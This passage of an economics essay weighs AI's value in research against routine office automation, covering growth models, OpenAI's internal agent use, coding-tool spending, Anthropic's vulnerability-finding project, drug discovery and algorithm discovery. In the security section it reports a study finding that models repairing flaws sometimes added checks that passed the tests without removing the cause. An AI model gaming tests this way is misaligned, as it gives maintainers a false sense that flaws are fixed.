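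Erdil and Barnett could accept all of this. They agree that new technology is essential in the long run, and say only that formal research is a smaller part of it than people think, since firms also improve by making things and copying each other. The disagreement is about how much of that practical learning would have happened without the research behind it. Growth accounting measures only what accompanied growth, so it can't show what would have happened without the research.

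Growth figures also leave out most of the value of better health. A cure for a common cancer might add only a little to output. So even if routine office work adds more to output, research could still be AI's most valuable use for human welfare, which is closer to what Amodei and Hassabis were talking about.

#### What a dollar of research returns

In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones says that society gets back at least $5 for every dollar it spends on research. Jones and Summers (2020) similarly concluded in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* that the benefits are many times the cost, even under conservative assumptions. They allowed for the time ideas take to spread, the extra equipment needed to use them, health gains, and benefits to other countries.

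The basic method is simple. Imagine that a country stops all research for one year. It saves what the research would have cost, but from then on it is a year behind where it would have been. If research costs 3% of national income and money earns 5% a year, then:

return per dollar = yearly growth due to research ÷ (5% × 3%)

The return on research depends on how much growth it causes. Even with the 0.4 points a year estimated by Erdil and Barnett, who are critics of the case for research, a dollar of research returns about $2.70. If research drives all 0.8 points of growth in total factor productivity, it returns about $5.30. If it drives the whole 1.9 points of growth, which seems unlikely, it returns almost $13. These figures are rough, and accounting for the delay before ideas come into use would lower them.

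The high return on research doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett. Research can return a great deal per dollar and still account for a small part of growth, because it is a small part of the economy, around 3% according to Jones (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The high return matters more for deciding where to put the next AI tool than for predicting where most AI will be used.

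#### Who gets the money

The people who pay for research receive very little of this return. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that producers kept only a minuscule part of the gains from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the producers' share as about 2.2%.

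This means profits are a very poor guide to the value of research, so a survey of operating profit will make breakthroughs look much less valuable than they are. But Erdil and Barnett use the same fact to predict how companies will use AI. A firm that automates its own invoices keeps the saving, at least until its competitors do the same, whereas most of the benefit of a discovery goes to others. They therefore expect AI companies to earn more from systems that browse the web and operate ordinary business software than from models that reason like a Nobel laureate.

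They may be right about revenue. If so, there is a case for governments and charities to pay for AI in research, because the market will supply too little of it, as it already does with research.

Critics also doubt that AI will automate ordinary jobs first. The first capable agents may be expensive to run, and AI researchers are among the best-paid workers anywhere, so replacing some of their labour would be worth a high price. AI companies know that work better than any other, hold years of records of it, and face few rules about who may do it. Frequent failure is also more acceptable in research than in a job like surgery, and a system with one excellent idea and 99 bad ones can be very useful to a scientist. Governments may also care more about chips, weapons and cyber defence than about total output, and so put AI to work in those fields first, even if it would add more to growth elsewhere.

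### Research as a chain of tasks

To estimate how much AI would speed up research, Jones models a research project as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines such as microscopes, centrifuges and software. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as it can. The effect of AI then depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how much better or cheaper it is than a person at those tasks, and how much one slow task holds up the others.

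The last of these is the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones gives the example of a rocket, which doesn't fly without an engine, however good its other parts are. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In the typical field, progress behaved like a harmonic mean of the tasks, a kind of average in which the low numbers count most.

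Suppose research consists of two tasks of equal weight, each with a speed of 1. If one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean of the two speeds rises only from 1 to 2. The laboratory no longer has to spend money on that task, so it can also spend twice as much on the slow one, which doubles progress again and makes research four times as fast.

For any case where AI does some of the tasks perfectly and for nothing, the model reduces to a short formula:

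speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of research spending that went on the other tasks)²

Jones assumes that researchers' pay makes up about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials the rest. The table shows the most AI could do in each case.

| Tasks that AI does perfectly and for nothing | Spending on the other tasks | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
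| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and half of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

Having AI take over more human tasks brings large returns, while adding intelligence to tasks that machines already do brings small ones. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over at least roughly half of what human researchers do now, however capable it is. If it took over 60% of their tasks, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive as they are today. If it took over 80%, they would have to become only about ten times as productive.

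In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a very capable model working much faster than people. By Jones's figures, these geniuses would not speed a field up tenfold if more than half of its human work had to happen outside a computer. Amodei considers similar limits in the essay, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and which other factors limit progress once intelligence is plentiful.

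The model also weakens the third step in Erdil and Barnett's argument, which relies on how hard it is to automate research completely. Suppose AI perfectly did the six of 14 medical research tasks they thought it could do, and all 14 took equal time. Those six would account for about 29% of research spending, and the formula gives an almost twofold speed-up. So AI could make a large difference to medical research long before it could run a laboratory by itself. The real speed-up would be smaller, because AI makes mistakes and laboratories could not easily hire people to do twice as much of the remaining work. Jones assumes that they can hire at current wages, which is reasonable for one laboratory but much less so for a whole field.

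#### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones's favourite evidence comes from economics. A computer can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, while the arithmetic would take a person a lifetime. Yet nobody in the San Francisco Fed audience would have said that economists now learn about the economy ten times faster than before statistical software. Economists still lack good data, questions and theories. Similarly, in biology, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but most of the steps in making a drug come afterwards.

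A critic could object that science depends on its best ideas, so a hundred failures don't matter if one idea succeeds. Jones's picture of creativity allows for this. In the talk, he describes researchers walking down a corridor of closed doors, most of which open onto broom cupboards and a few onto palaces. People mostly try doors close to what they already know. In work by Jones and colleagues, papers and patents did worse on average the further they strayed from their authors' earlier work, and the penalty has grown since the 1970s as each researcher has mastered a smaller part of what is known. A language model has read across all fields and could suggest ideas that no specialist would think of.

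Both views can be right because they describe different stages of research. The best idea matters most when researchers choose what to work on, while the weakest step limits their progress when they carry it out. AI that supplies many more good ideas will help a great deal in fields where tests are quick and need few people, and less where each test takes a year and a team of technicians. Jones expects the largest gains in work that is almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

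The estimate of the bottlenecks may not apply to AI, though. Ahmadpoor and Jones based it on differences between the people on research teams, and AI may not fit into a team in the same way. Some steps are also slow only because people are slow, so a model that reads every paper overnight may remove delays that researchers thought were an unavoidable part of the science.

Only part of a large speed-up in some fields would show up in national productivity, because that depends heavily on areas that improve slowly, such as restaurants, schools and construction. Jones says that computers now do about 10<sup>17</sup> times as many calculations per dollar as they did 50 years ago, yet total factor productivity has only about tripled.

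### A one-time gain against faster growth

Research still matters despite these limits because its gains can build up. The 0.56% gain from routine office work in the earlier example is a level effect. If AI in research instead raised growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, that would be a growth effect. The table shows how much extra output each would give, as a percentage of one year's output. It ignores compounding, which would make little difference over 20 years.

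| Year | Office work, that year | Research, that year | Office work, total so far | Research, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 21.0 |

The country's yearly gain from AI in research overtakes its gain from AI in office work in the sixth year. The total gain from research catches up in the eleventh year, or in the twelfth with later output discounted at 5% a year.

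Research now contributes 0.4 percentage points to growth, so it would have to go 25% faster to add another 0.1. By Jones's formula, AI would achieve that by taking over tasks that make up about 11% of research spending, if it did them perfectly and at no cost. That seems within reach of tools that write code, search the literature and analyse data. If research costs 3% of national income, those tasks cost about 0.3% of national income, much less than the 4.5% spent on routine office tasks.

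Delay could weaken the case for research, since a new drug or material takes years to reach customers. If every idea took ten years to have any effect, the annual gains from research would not overtake those from office work until the sixteenth year, or the cumulative gains until the 27th. A company that needs a return within three years, or a minister facing an election, may reasonably prefer the office tools.

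The second is that ideas get harder to find. Jones cites evidence that each further step takes more effort, both for computer chips and for the economy as a whole, and concludes that a sudden improvement in AI would probably have a larger effect at first than later. If the extra 0.1 points of growth halved every ten years, output would pass the 0.56% mark in the eighth year but level off at about 1.4% above where it would otherwise have been. Research would then raise the level of output over several decades without permanently raising its growth rate, though the gain would still be more than twice as large as the one from office work. Growth would stay higher permanently only if AI kept improving.

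A modest rise in the growth rate makes a large difference if it lasts. Jones compares growth of 1.8% a year, about the historical rate, with 2.6%, the rate after a 44% speed-up. After 150 years, people would be about 15 times as rich as they are today at the slower rate and about 50 times as rich at the faster one.

### What AI now does inside research

The best data on AI in research come from OpenAI, which measures its own staff. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by people in the company's research organisation. Agents did more of every kind of research work than in January. Writing research code was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and monitoring experiments had grown notably since then. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

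Much of this work is routine in the sense used for office work. Someone who watches a training run, the long computation that produces a model, knows what a healthy run looks like and has to notice when something goes wrong. Troubleshooting is similar. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them.

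EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's November update. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours.

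OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The bias could go either way. People may hand over harder work as they come to trust the tools, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may have learned which jobs to avoid, which would exaggerate it.

Using agents this heavily is expensive. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, the price of about 1,700 Copilot licences. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that total use is still rising very fast. OpenAI doesn't pay itself list prices, but few university laboratories could afford to work like this.

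Spending and the volume of output are poor measures of discovery. *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but nobody suggests that research there went 50 times faster. EconoTimes describes a more useful survey question, in which the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep their coding agents. If three people with agents can do the work of five without, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. The true gain is probably lower, because the question was hypothetical and a smaller team would also have more computing power per person.

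Researchers would also rather lose people than computing power, which fits Erdil and Barnett's view that experiments are the bottleneck in AI research. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as others ease, and overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired far more computing power, so the increase can't all be due to the agents.

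Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to follow up, and that the company calls humans "still central" to the work. OpenAI's September report found that, over the previous six months, somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that agents completed successfully. AI research is close to the best case for help from agents because almost all of it happens on computers. A cancer laboratory could give the same agents its data analysis and paperwork, but it would still have to wait for its cells to grow.

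## What the strongest models earn in specialised fields

Supporters of the strongest models usually point to software, security, drug discovery and mathematics. These fields differ in who pays and how long a good answer takes to produce revenue. Software is the only one where customers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on general-purpose AI models.

### Software

Companies spent $34.0 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, 7.7 times as much as in 2025, and $25.0 billion on general AI chatbots, three times as much. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) takes these figures from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers and combined their answers with its own market analysis. Those growth rates put 2025 spending at about $4.4 billion for coding tools and $8.3 billion for chatbots, so coding went from about half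 of chatbot spending to well above it in one year. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to present coding as a large market.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex accounted for $24.0 billion of the coding total, more than twice what Microsoft's 30 million Copilot licences would bring in at list price.

Claude Code reached a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $1 billion within six months of its launch in mid-2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that the run rate was about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and over $14 billion in June, but barely moved in July, while Codex kept growing quickly. The later figures are less certain because they include estimates from an outside sales-tracking firm.

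The companies selling the strongest models are starting to make money. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes Anthropic's growth largely to companies that want Claude for coding, and reports that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. But Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. That is about 12 years of revenue at the $65 billion run rate it had reportedly reached by the end of July, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

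#### What the buyers get

Sales show what buyers expect a tool to be worth, but a company that pays by use can cut back within weeks if the tool disappoints. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that Claude Code gets expensive quickly if nobody manages its token use, and that some organisations have already pulled back. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive", which seems too harsh, since the survey covered AI in general and a 5% saving can far exceed the cost of the tool that produced it.

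A coding agent has to save much more time than an office assistant to cover its cost. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour and the agent's charges come to $1,000 a month, the agent has to save ten hours a month, or about half an hour per working day. A $30 Copilot licence needed to save only 36 minutes a month.

Agents probably meet that threshold for many developers, because they can save hours on a single job. *The AI Value Levers*, a study from Harvard University's Belfer Center, quotes Chris Price, chief information officer of the travel company Navan, who says that AI tools have cut the "story points" in coding tasks by as much as two thirds in some cases. Story points are developers' own estimates of effort. Since two thirds is the largest reduction, Navan's average saving must be smaller.

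Peter Swartz, chief science officer of the supply-chain software company Altana, said in the same study that demand for software always exceeds supply, because every product has a backlog of bugs and requested features. If so, companies will use much of the saved time to write more software. Customers may like the new features, but writing them won't reduce the wage bill.

#### Frontier work or routine work

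In ordinary programming, AI speeds up existing work, but judging by spending, much of that work seems to need the strongest models. Companies could already buy coding tools in 2025, and they spent $4.4 billion on them. The other $30 billion or so came within a year in which agents became able to finish jobs of several hours.

Better models are probably not the only reason two products lead. An agent that plans, tests and retries uses many more tokens than a tool that completes a line of code, so a company can spend more without getting proportionally more. Habit matters too. Rojas writes that an engineering team that has built its tests and review process around one model finds it hard to switch and tends to renew the contract. So the two products' lead is weaker evidence than it first appears that customers need the best model.

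Programming also suits agents because of how the work is organised, which has little to do with its difficulty. 字母榜 points out that programmers already work at a computer, with clearly defined tasks, a shared store of code and automatic tests, so they can tell whether the AI has finished the job. A stronger model's extra ability turns into finished work because somebody can easily check the results. A policy paper has no automatic tests, so a company that gave its policy staff the same model might gain much less.

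Most of the money therefore goes to routine but specialised work that needs a strong model. This is evidence that frontier models are valuable, but it does little to show that their value comes from breakthroughs.

#### Building software instead of buying it

For the companies in McKinsey's survey that build software with AI instead of buying it, the saving depends mostly on upkeep. For example, a developer with an agent might spend 80 hours replacing a subscription that costs $60,000 a year. The developer's time would cost $8,000, and the agent would cost another $2,000. If upkeep takes four hours a week, it adds $20,000 a year, so the company saves $30,000 in the first year and $40,000 a year after that. If upkeep takes 12 hours a week, it costs $60,000 a year, as much as the subscription did.

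The software supplier loses what the customer stops paying, so national income rises by less than the customer saves. It still rises because the developer can use the freed money and time for something else. Companies that build their own tools also become responsible for finding and fixing the security flaws in them.

### Security

Finding security flaws is the clearest case of work that older models could hardly do. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws in software, the best language models' scores rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic adds that the volunteers who maintain open-source programs used to receive mostly worthless reports from AI and now receive good ones.

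In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they can find security flaws before attackers do. By June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Seven months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. The table uses figures from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

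| Entries in the ledger, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Candidates that Anthropic has made public | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Only 0.6% of the candidates are marked as fixed. That percentage is unfair to Anthropic because it counts flaws that nobody has reported yet, which maintainers can't fix. Of the roughly 5,100 candidates that maintainers have either fixed or still have pending, about 4% are fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger covers only open-source software. When Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and repairs it quietly, the fix doesn't appear.

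VulnCheck's point about the trend is stronger. Since the start of September the ledger has gained almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The Microsoft and Cisco fixes that the ledger leaves out can't explain that, since it left them out before September too.

#### Why so few flaws get fixed

People have to check each finding, and there are too few reviewers. In October Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate findings and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand in six months. At 1,000 a month, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing more.

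Anthropic has responded with OSS Scanner, a free scanning service that open-source projects can choose to join. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves maintainers to check the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring files, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports because they did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six as low-risk flaws, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). If each report took two hours to assess, that is about 11 hours of work per confirmed flaw. Curl's maintainers have been fixing flaws for many years, so a less polished project would probably get more from a scan.

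AI has more trouble fixing software flaws than finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of help. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and changed nothing else about how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. The models often closed some routes of attack but left others open, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause.

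The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, deliberately chose hard cases. Newer models released since then may do better. But a wrong repair can be worse than none, because the maintainers stop looking at the problem, so an experienced engineer still has to read every repair.

#### Who pays and what it is worth

Almost nobody pays for the open-source part of this work. Anthropic pledged $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, according to 量子位. Partners can use the credits to search software for flaws and repair it, but people who know the code have scarce time, and only the $4 million could pay for it.

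Fixing a software flaw is worth the chance that someone would have exploited it, multiplied by the harm they would have done. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, known as CVEs, to Anthropic, and knew of two that attackers had exploited, or a little under 0.5%. If we assume that an exploited flaw does $5 million of damage on average, fixing one of these flaws is worth about $23,000 on average. Attackers have had only a few months to exploit the newest ones, so the true chance may be higher.

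A few flaws also matter far more than the average suggests. 量子位 mentions that AI found a major flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites, and 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Preventing one worldwide attack could cover the cost of the whole effort. But no company would record that gain as income, because nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen. Finding a flaw also brings no gain until someone fixes it.

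### Drug discovery

The useful AI in drug discovery has mostly been specialised software rather than general-purpose models. AlphaFold's predictions, for example, help chemists design molecules that fit a protein. By late 2025 Google DeepMind counted more than three million AlphaFold users in over 190 countries, and its database of about 200 million predicted structures was free. The Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new, experimentally determined protein structures. AlphaFold probably didn't cause all of that increase, because productive laboratories may adopt new tools sooner. AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020, so the benefit didn't depend on this year's strongest models.

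Knowing more structures is still a long way from having a medicine. The best test of AI-designed drugs is whether they help patients, and results through 2025 were mixed.

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, is the most complete example. AI suggested both the protein to target and the molecule to target it. In a trial of 71 patients with a fatal lung-scarring disease, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and drugs that look good in small trials often fail in large ones.

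Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further, succeeding in two large trials in 2025. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with simulation software from the company Schrödinger, and the Japanese drug company Takeda paid $4 billion up front for it in 2023. Whether AI designed it is debatable, since the software relied heavily on the physics of how molecules bind. Recursion, another company that builds its research around AI, dropped its drug for a brain blood-vessel disease in 2025 after longer-term results did not confirm an early benefit.

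In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in first-stage trials, which mainly test safety, far more than the usual half or so. In second-stage trials, which test whether the drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. Ten is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that AI has become good at designing molecules the body tolerates and is not yet better than people at choosing what those molecules should target.

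#### The years that trials take

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from first idea to approval, and roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials are never approved. If a drug takes 12 years, with five for discovery and laboratory work, six for trials and one for regulatory review, using AI to halve the first part would cut the total to nine and a half years, about a fifth less. Insilico used AI to pick its molecule, rentosertib, in about 18 months, much less than usual, but six years after the project began the drug had not finished its second stage of trials.

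Speeding up single steps helps even less. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which writes and improves algorithms, made Schrödinger's molecular simulations roughly four times as fast. Gabriel Marques, a technical lead at Schrödinger, says in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that companies can now screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. If that cuts a three-month step to one week, it saves about 12 weeks, or 2% of the 12 years.

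Choosing better drugs to test would matter more than speed, because most of the money in drug development goes on trials. If one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds, a company has to test ten, on average, to get one medicine. If AI raised the success rate to 15%, the company would have to test fewer than seven. The second-stage results show no sign of such an improvement yet, though more capable models could well bring one.

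Until then, drug companies are also earning returns from using AI on paperwork. *The AI Value Levers* reports that Novo Nordisk used the time it saved on clinical documents to take over work it had been paying outside agencies to do, removing an expense, as Domino's did with its consultants. Gilead Sciences is building its own drafting system and expects its medical writers to spend the saved time working with other teams, so its gain depends on how they use that time.

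### Mathematics and computing

Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing, and training an AI model consists largely of it. The method taught in schools takes n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large tables can be cut into four blocks, each block into four more, and so on, and repeating the saving at every level reduces the total to about n<sup>2.81</sup> steps.

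The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can reach. Over the following decades mathematicians lowered the best known value to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that several human researchers have since reproduced the result by other routes. In November OpenAI released a proof that nothing lower is possible, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Reaching 9/4 is a breakthrough that weaker models had not achieved.

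It also has almost no practical use. Maier writes that it would not change practical computing, because the exponent describes how the work grows as tables get larger and ignores the constant factor that multiplies it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's October release, notes that the first proof shows that a fast method must exist but does not construct one, and that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

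Four weeks later a human mathematician did construct one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, starts from one of OpenAI's steps and packs c + 2 multiplications of polynomials into c. The exponent approaches 9/4 as c grows. By Pass's formula, c = 10 gives an exponent of about 2.367, which beats the old record, and c = 100 gives about 2.261. But with a large c each round of packing saves only a little, so the method needs many rounds and very large blocks before it gains anything. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

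Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications by the school method. The new method takes a billion steps (10,000<sup>2.25</sup>) multiplied by a fixed factor. If that factor is a million, the new method is a thousand times slower. The two methods would be equally fast at 100 million rows, where a single table fills about 80 petabytes, the capacity of several thousand large hard drives. Pass describes the real factors as enormous, so the break-even size is probably far larger.

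The result still has some value to specialists. Many algorithms for networks and equations have running times that depend on the exponent, so lowering it speeds them up in theory. Someone may also find a practical use for the proof techniques. None of this earns OpenAI anything directly, and the results are public.

#### Algorithms that already save money

AlphaEvolve works on less famous problems that someone has a reason to pay to solve. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) describes a process in which the user supplies a working program, a description of the problem and code that scores solutions. Google's Gemini models write many variations of the program, the scoring code tests them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

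One of the routines AlphaEvolve improved does matrix multiplication for Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the work, which made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine takes up about a twentieth of training time. The improvement is a much smaller mathematical achievement than lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication, but it saves money every time Google trains a model.

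AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. For every $10 billion a year that Google spends on owning and running data centres, that is worth about $70 million. By 2026 AlphaEvolve had also cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does when it stores data, and had found in two days a way to manage short-term memory that would have taken people months. These figures come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, but the company has little reason to run worse software in its own data centres.

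The gains come from scale. Hardly anyone would notice a 0.7% improvement in a company with ten servers. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routes by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. At an assumed $2 a kilometre, that is about $30,000, less than one analyst's salary. The same improvement across a large delivery network would be worth millions.

AlphaEvolve's results are new methods, so they count as breakthroughs, though mostly small ones. They don't all need the strongest models. The system uses a fast, cheap Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one for deeper suggestions, and Google had the scheduling and training gains by 2025. A reliable scoring program matters at least as much as a strong model. AlphaEvolve only works on problems where code can tell a better solution from a worse one, which excludes most of what managers do.

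### Firms that innovate and firms that cut costs

*The AI Value Levers* argues that firms that use AI to develop new products and methods do better than firms that use it to save labour. Its author interviewed 30 people, mostly executives, about 22 uses of generative AI that they believed had helped their business. Of those uses, 91% automated work that employees had done, 64% sped up a slow process and 36% added something new to a product or to what the business could do. The study concludes that companies concentrate too much on saving labour.

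The interviews can't show which kind of use pays better. The author found the executives through personal contacts, asked only about successes, and chose not to discuss costs, savings or revenue. The percentages also add up to far more than 100% because the same use often does several things. An accounting firm that saves hours to take on more clients is both cutting labour and growing, so the study has no separate groups of innovators and cost-cutters to compare.

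The accounting firm Aprio plans to spend $300 million on AI over five years and says the programme frees about 20,000 more staff hours every four months. If each saving happens only once, the total over five years is 300,000 hours, worth $30 million at an assumed $100 an hour. If each saving recurs in every later four-month period, the total is 2.4 million hours, worth $240 million. Both totals fall short of the $300 million. If Aprio could sell the 2.4 million hours to clients at $200 each, they would bring in $480 million. Those sales would make the spending worthwhile, but they depend on first freeing the hours through routine automation.

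#### What the comparison rests on

The study draws on other research for its evidence that innovators do better. It cites Tania Babina and colleagues (2024), who followed around 2,000 companies from 2010 to 2018. Those that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and stock market value, and the growth seemed to come more from new products than from lower costs. The study also cites the survey of finance executives by Baslandze and colleagues, which linked gains in revenue per worker to better products and to reaching customers.

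Growing companies have more money to spend on AI and more new products to launch, so AI investment could be a result of growth instead of its cause. Babina and colleagues partly addressed this problem by looking at firms that could hire AI specialists more easily because of their existing links with universities strong in AI research. Those links are less likely to depend on how fast a firm is growing now, which makes it more believable that AI investment helped companies grow. The study did not compare firms by what they were trying to achieve, so it doesn't show that a firm that chose innovation did better than it would have by cutting costs.

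Sales growth, like revenue per worker, leaves out savings on existing work, so comparing profits would be fairer. AI from 2010 to 2018 mostly made predictions, such as which customers would buy something. The Belfer study finds no reason to doubt that generative AI works the same way. But a tool that drafts text is much better suited to saving labour than one that forecasts demand, so the balance could easily have changed.

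Some of the study's examples show that innovation doesn't guarantee a profit either. Envisioning, a small consultancy, realised that AI would make its research cheap for everyone, so it now gives some clients the research free and charges for live sessions where executives discuss it. The clients gain, but the firm has had to change its business to keep its income.

A convincing test would randomly assign similar firms to use AI either for new products or for existing work, then compare their profits a few years later. No company would agree to have its strategy chosen at random, but a large one could run a similar test across its own divisions. Without such a test, the claim that innovation pays better than cost-cutting is plausible and fits the evidence, but nobody has shown that a typical firm would earn more by switching.
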